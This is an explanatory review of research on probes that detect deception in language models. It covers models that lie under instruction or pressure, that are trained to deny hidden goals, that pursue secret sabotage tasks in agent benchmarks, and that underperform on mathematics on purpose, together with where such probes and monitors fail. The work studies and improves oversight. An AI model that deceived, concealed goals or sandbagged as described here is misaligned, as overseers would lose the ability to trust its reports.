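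Liars' Bench, a collection that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, contains several kinds of lie that the models generated themselves. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on other data, including chats in which the model lies by fabricating, omitting or exaggerating, and tested them on four of its datasets. These are the AUROCs for ordinary linear probes at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B:

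| Dataset | What counts as a lie | 20% of the way through | 66% of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Following an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender after training to keep it secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Choosing an answer it doesn't believe to a question about hazardous knowledge | 0.64 | 0.31 |
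| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The lies in the first row are about the model itself, so "contradicts a fact in the prompt" is a less likely label. "Instructed lying" remains possible, because the model is instructed to persuade here too.

In the last row, the probe ranks lies and honest answers almost exactly backwards. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials made under safety pressure in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that the probe partly tracks departures from what the model's training favours. When someone asks for help with something hazardous, denying all knowledge is the cautious reply and admitting knowledge is risky, so such a probe would rank these answers backwards even if the model represented all lies alike. Researchers could check this by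 adding true denials about hazardous tasks that the model can't do. If these score like the false denials, the probe is responding to denial or caution.

Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe within that dataset, and it reached 0.94 to 0.95, so the activations do contain information that separates the two kinds of answer. But a probe trained that way can use any difference between them.

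Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily such a reversal can arise. In a small game, a model knows whether a secret value is 0 or 1. It should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. If researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are the same in every example, so nobody can say which of them the probe has learned. With rivals the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

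AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the last layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from separating the two labels. Still, an AUROC near zero doesn't show that the truth is missing from the activations.

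### Setting truth against its rivals

Von Klinski and colleagues applied this idea to published probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models answering questions as either a helpful assistant or one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. At first, every true answer came after the assistant's prompt and every false one after a character's. They then put both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed by detecting which prompt was used.

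Three further tests set truth against one rival each:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't require the character to say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

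The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, grouped by what each probe learned from:

| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
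| Chats that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The study's own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first column rules out very little, because the prompt alone predicts the answer. The second rules out the prompt as an explanation, and two of the probes score below 0.5 there. The last column supports the suspicion raised by the Boeing example. Every earlier probe in the table tends to score an answer that breaks an instruction as less truthful than one that follows it, even when the instruction is only about the brackets.

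Compliance can't explain all the failures, though. The probe trained on chats that repeat or contradict the prompt scored 0.032 on the bracket test but 0.901 with the character prompts, even though the true answer goes against the prompt in both. Following a format and staying in character may be different things inside the model.

The study's probe was trained on simple facts, including questions for which the prompt required the wrong answer. Its perfect score on compliance is therefore not very surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. Its score of 0.976 with the character prompts is more impressive, because its training data included no such characters. The probe could still be detecting either false answers or answers that contradict the model's belief. These are the same answers in this study, because the researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. To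 separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the model is sincerely wrong.

### The newest probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues, mainly at the safety research group FAR.AI, have the strongest results so far. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. Most end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the set combines honest and dishonest first answers with honest and dishonest replies to the follow-up. "Yes" is a lie after a dishonest answer but true after an honest one, so neither the word "Yes" nor an earlier lie can predict the label by itself. This rules out both as rival explanations of what the direction tracks. The researchers also balanced the set for length and number of messages.

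The probes were tested on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a hidden one as well. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, the best probe identified the steps that served the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that used only the agent's visible actions. Steps that an agent took before starting on its hidden task counted as innocent, so a probe that responded only to the secret instructions would have raised many false alarms. The high AUROC is therefore some evidence against "has instructions to deceive" as the label, but it isn't decisive, because the innocent class also included every step from runs with no secret instructions.

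Some of these probes are not directions. On Kimi K3, an average of linear probes scored 0.89, while two designs that combine many layers and tokens scored 0.98. On the other large models, the simpler designs did nearly as well.

The most informative test used versions of one model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions could give the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Topic, style and other features of the visible text can't explain this result, because the text was the same in both cases. A test on transcripts alone couldn't rule them out. In other comparisons, a single version denied both its own goal and goals it didn't have, so differences in weights between versions can't be the whole explanation either.

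One version of the model provides some evidence that the probe detects more than a goal the model has practised. This version promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with customers on the free plan. The probe caught 94 per cent of its denials to business customers at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free customers. The weights and the goal were the same in both cases, so a probe that detected only familiarity with the goal should have flagged denials to both groups.

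Asking the model may work about as well as using the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had been truthful, then compared how likely it was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it. Across the eight versions, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

*AgentDecept* (2026) illustrates a different rival. Its probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of what Gemini, another company's model, had done. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. Since GLM was only reading, the probe can't have detected GLM's own intention to deceive. "This text contains falsification" is a better label. For an auditor that may be enough, but good results on someone else's transcripts don't show that a probe detects a model's own lies. (Nearly all the examples in FIBS also came from other models, which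 is why its tests on models' own behaviour matter so much.)

The same study shows that AUROC can overstate how well a probe works at low false-alarm rates. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the cases, but at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent.

### Two traits and three methods

Most of these tests examine one rival at a time. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations at once. They treated each test as a combination of a trait and a method because a score depends on both.

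In one of their examples, classmates rated schoolchildren's honesty and courtesy, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12, while the classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74. A child's "honesty" rating therefore reflected how classmates rated that child in general more than it reflected whatever the other test measured.

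For the deception claim, the traits could be deception, as defined above, and role-play, in which the model speaks as a character. The researchers need responses in which the two vary separately. A model playing a pirate can explain the tides correctly, and a model playing a salesperson can hide a fault from a customer who takes every word seriously. The model can also tell the truth or lie without playing a character. For each trait, the researchers train a probe, compute a mean-difference direction and have the behaviour rated by people who see the evidence about what the model believes.

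All the correlations in this matrix are invented. D stands for deception and R for role-play. Bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait. Figures in brackets show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated on a paraphrase or by a second panel.

| | D, probe | R, probe | D, mean difference | R, mean difference | D, human | R, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
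| D, probe | (0.98) | | | | | |
| R, probe | 0.74 | (0.98) | | | | |
| D, mean difference | **0.65** | 0.41 | (0.98) | | | |
| R, mean difference | 0.41 | **0.65** | 0.74 | (0.98) | | |
| D, human | **0.52** | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.10 | (0.92) | |
| R, human | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.10 | **0.52** | 0.20 | (0.92) |

Campbell and Fiske apply four tests. The first requires the bold figures to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, and they are. A researcher who computed only the correlations for deception, 0.65 and 0.52, would probably report good agreement. The second requires each bold figure to exceed the correlations in its row and column between different traits measured by different methods. They do, since 0.65 is above 0.41 and 0.52 is above 0.10.

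The label fails the third test, which requires a measure to correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with a measure of a different trait that uses the same method. The deception probe correlates at 0.74 with the role-play probe, but at only 0.52 with people's ratings of deception. People's ratings of the two traits correlate at only 0.20, so the 0.74 must come mostly from something the two probes share. Both could be detecting any departure from the assistant's usual manner.

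The matrix also shows that the probe and the mean difference aren't independent methods. Deception measured by one correlates at 0.41 with role-play measured by the other, compared with 0.10 when one of the measures is a human rating. The invented figures come from a simple model in which deception accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in the deception probe's scores. Of the 0.65 correlation between the probe and the mean difference for deception, 0.30 comes from deception itself and 0.35 from shared error.

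The fourth test requires the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Two traits have only one relation, which is not enough to form a pattern, so the researchers would have to add a third trait, such as breaking an instruction. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison with hundreds of personality traits. The relations among the traits in a model's activations correlated at 0.77 with the relations in people's ratings of fictional characters.

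Natarajan and colleagues have published part of such a matrix for deception. They correlated the scores of probes for 16 kinds of deception and seven harmless behaviours, including role-play and joking. The harmless behaviours formed a separate cluster, which is encouraging. Several of the deception probes, such as those for white lies and forgery, correlated at 0.84 or more. But all the probes were trained with the same method, so these high correlations could reflect either a common core of deception or a quirk of that method. Campbell and Fiske warned that readers often miss this problem when they see only part of a matrix.

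The human ratings need checking too. Gupta and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the scenarios in the benchmark DeceptionBench lacked the facts needed to judge whether the model had lied, although its reported agreement with human judges was 97.1 per cent. The number of cases also matters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared two personality questionnaires across 25 models. The largest correlation was 0.53, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With 25 independent cases, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.16 to 0.76, which is too wide to tell whether the true correlation is below 0.74. With 400 cases, the interval runs from 0.44 to 0.59.

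### The claim, piece by piece

Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers should match their evidence to the kind of claim they make, as Lamsiyah and colleagues do for SAE features. Divided in the same spirit, the deception claim becomes several smaller ones:

| Claim | Test | Passing result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score detects deception | New scenarios, with the false-alarm rate fixed in advance | Catches most lies at a rate the developer can afford | Kinds of lie missing from the test |
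| It isn't only detecting suspicious text | The same denial from a model that has a hidden goal and one that doesn't | The lying model's denials score higher | Training on the goal may leave other traces |
| It isn't detecting factual error | Questions on which the model is sincerely wrong | Sincere errors score like correct answers | The researchers may have misjudged the model's belief |
| It isn't detecting broken instructions | True answers that break an instruction, false ones that follow it | AUROC well above 0.5 | Format and role may behave differently |
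| It isn't detecting role-play | The matrix of traits and methods | Agrees better with ratings of deception than with the role-play probe | Traits left out of the matrix |
| The model uses the direction when it deceives | Removal, with the usual controls for steering | Deception falls and honest role-play stays the same | Another direction may do the same job |

No probe in the published work has passed all six checks. The FIBS probes do best on the first two rows, and von Klinski and colleagues' probe does best on the fourth. That probe also handles false beliefs in character, but it is designed to classify the flat-earther as a liar, so it could fail the fifth row under the developer's definition.

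### Does a monitor need to measure anything?

A developer could object that most of these checks are unnecessary. A smoke alarm is useful whether it detects smoke or something else that fires produce, and a monitor that catches sabotage at a low cost is worth having whatever its score means. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using such probes on risky models now, and their results are a good reason to do so. If a developer's agents do the same kinds of task as the test agents, "flags steps like the sabotage in SHADE-Arena" is an adequate label, and the developer needs only the first row of the table.

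Developers want monitors mainly for cases they haven't tested. Suppose honest replies score 0 on average and lies score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.05 flags 2 per cent of honest replies and 83 per cent of lies. Now suppose every lie in the test came after an instruction to play a dishonest character, no honest reply did, and the instruction accounted for half of the 3-point gap. Lies told without the instruction then score 1.5 on average, and the monitor catches only 29 per cent of them. Honest replies given despite the instruction also score 1.5 on average, so the monitor wrongly flags 29 per cent of those.

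A second monitor whose whole gap came from deception would have produced the same results in the original test. To choose between the two, the developer has to find out what each one measures. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same problem with real probes. In the original test, a probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" did about as well as one trained on chats that repeat or contradict the prompt, scoring 0.901 to the other's 0.906. When true and false answers followed the same prompt, the first probe scored 0.328 and the second 0.901.

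Testing on more varied cases helps, and the FIBS probes kept improving as their training set grew. But someone has to decide which cases to add and how to label them, which Hollinsworth and colleagues could do because they had defined what they were looking for.

The definition also helped them investigate a failure. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on a version of the model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They suspected that, when asked without any context, this version didn't believe it had such a goal, so its denial wasn't knowingly false. When they included an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But if researchers can attribute every miss to a missing belief, no result can count against the label, so they need to establish what the model believes before they look at the probe's score.
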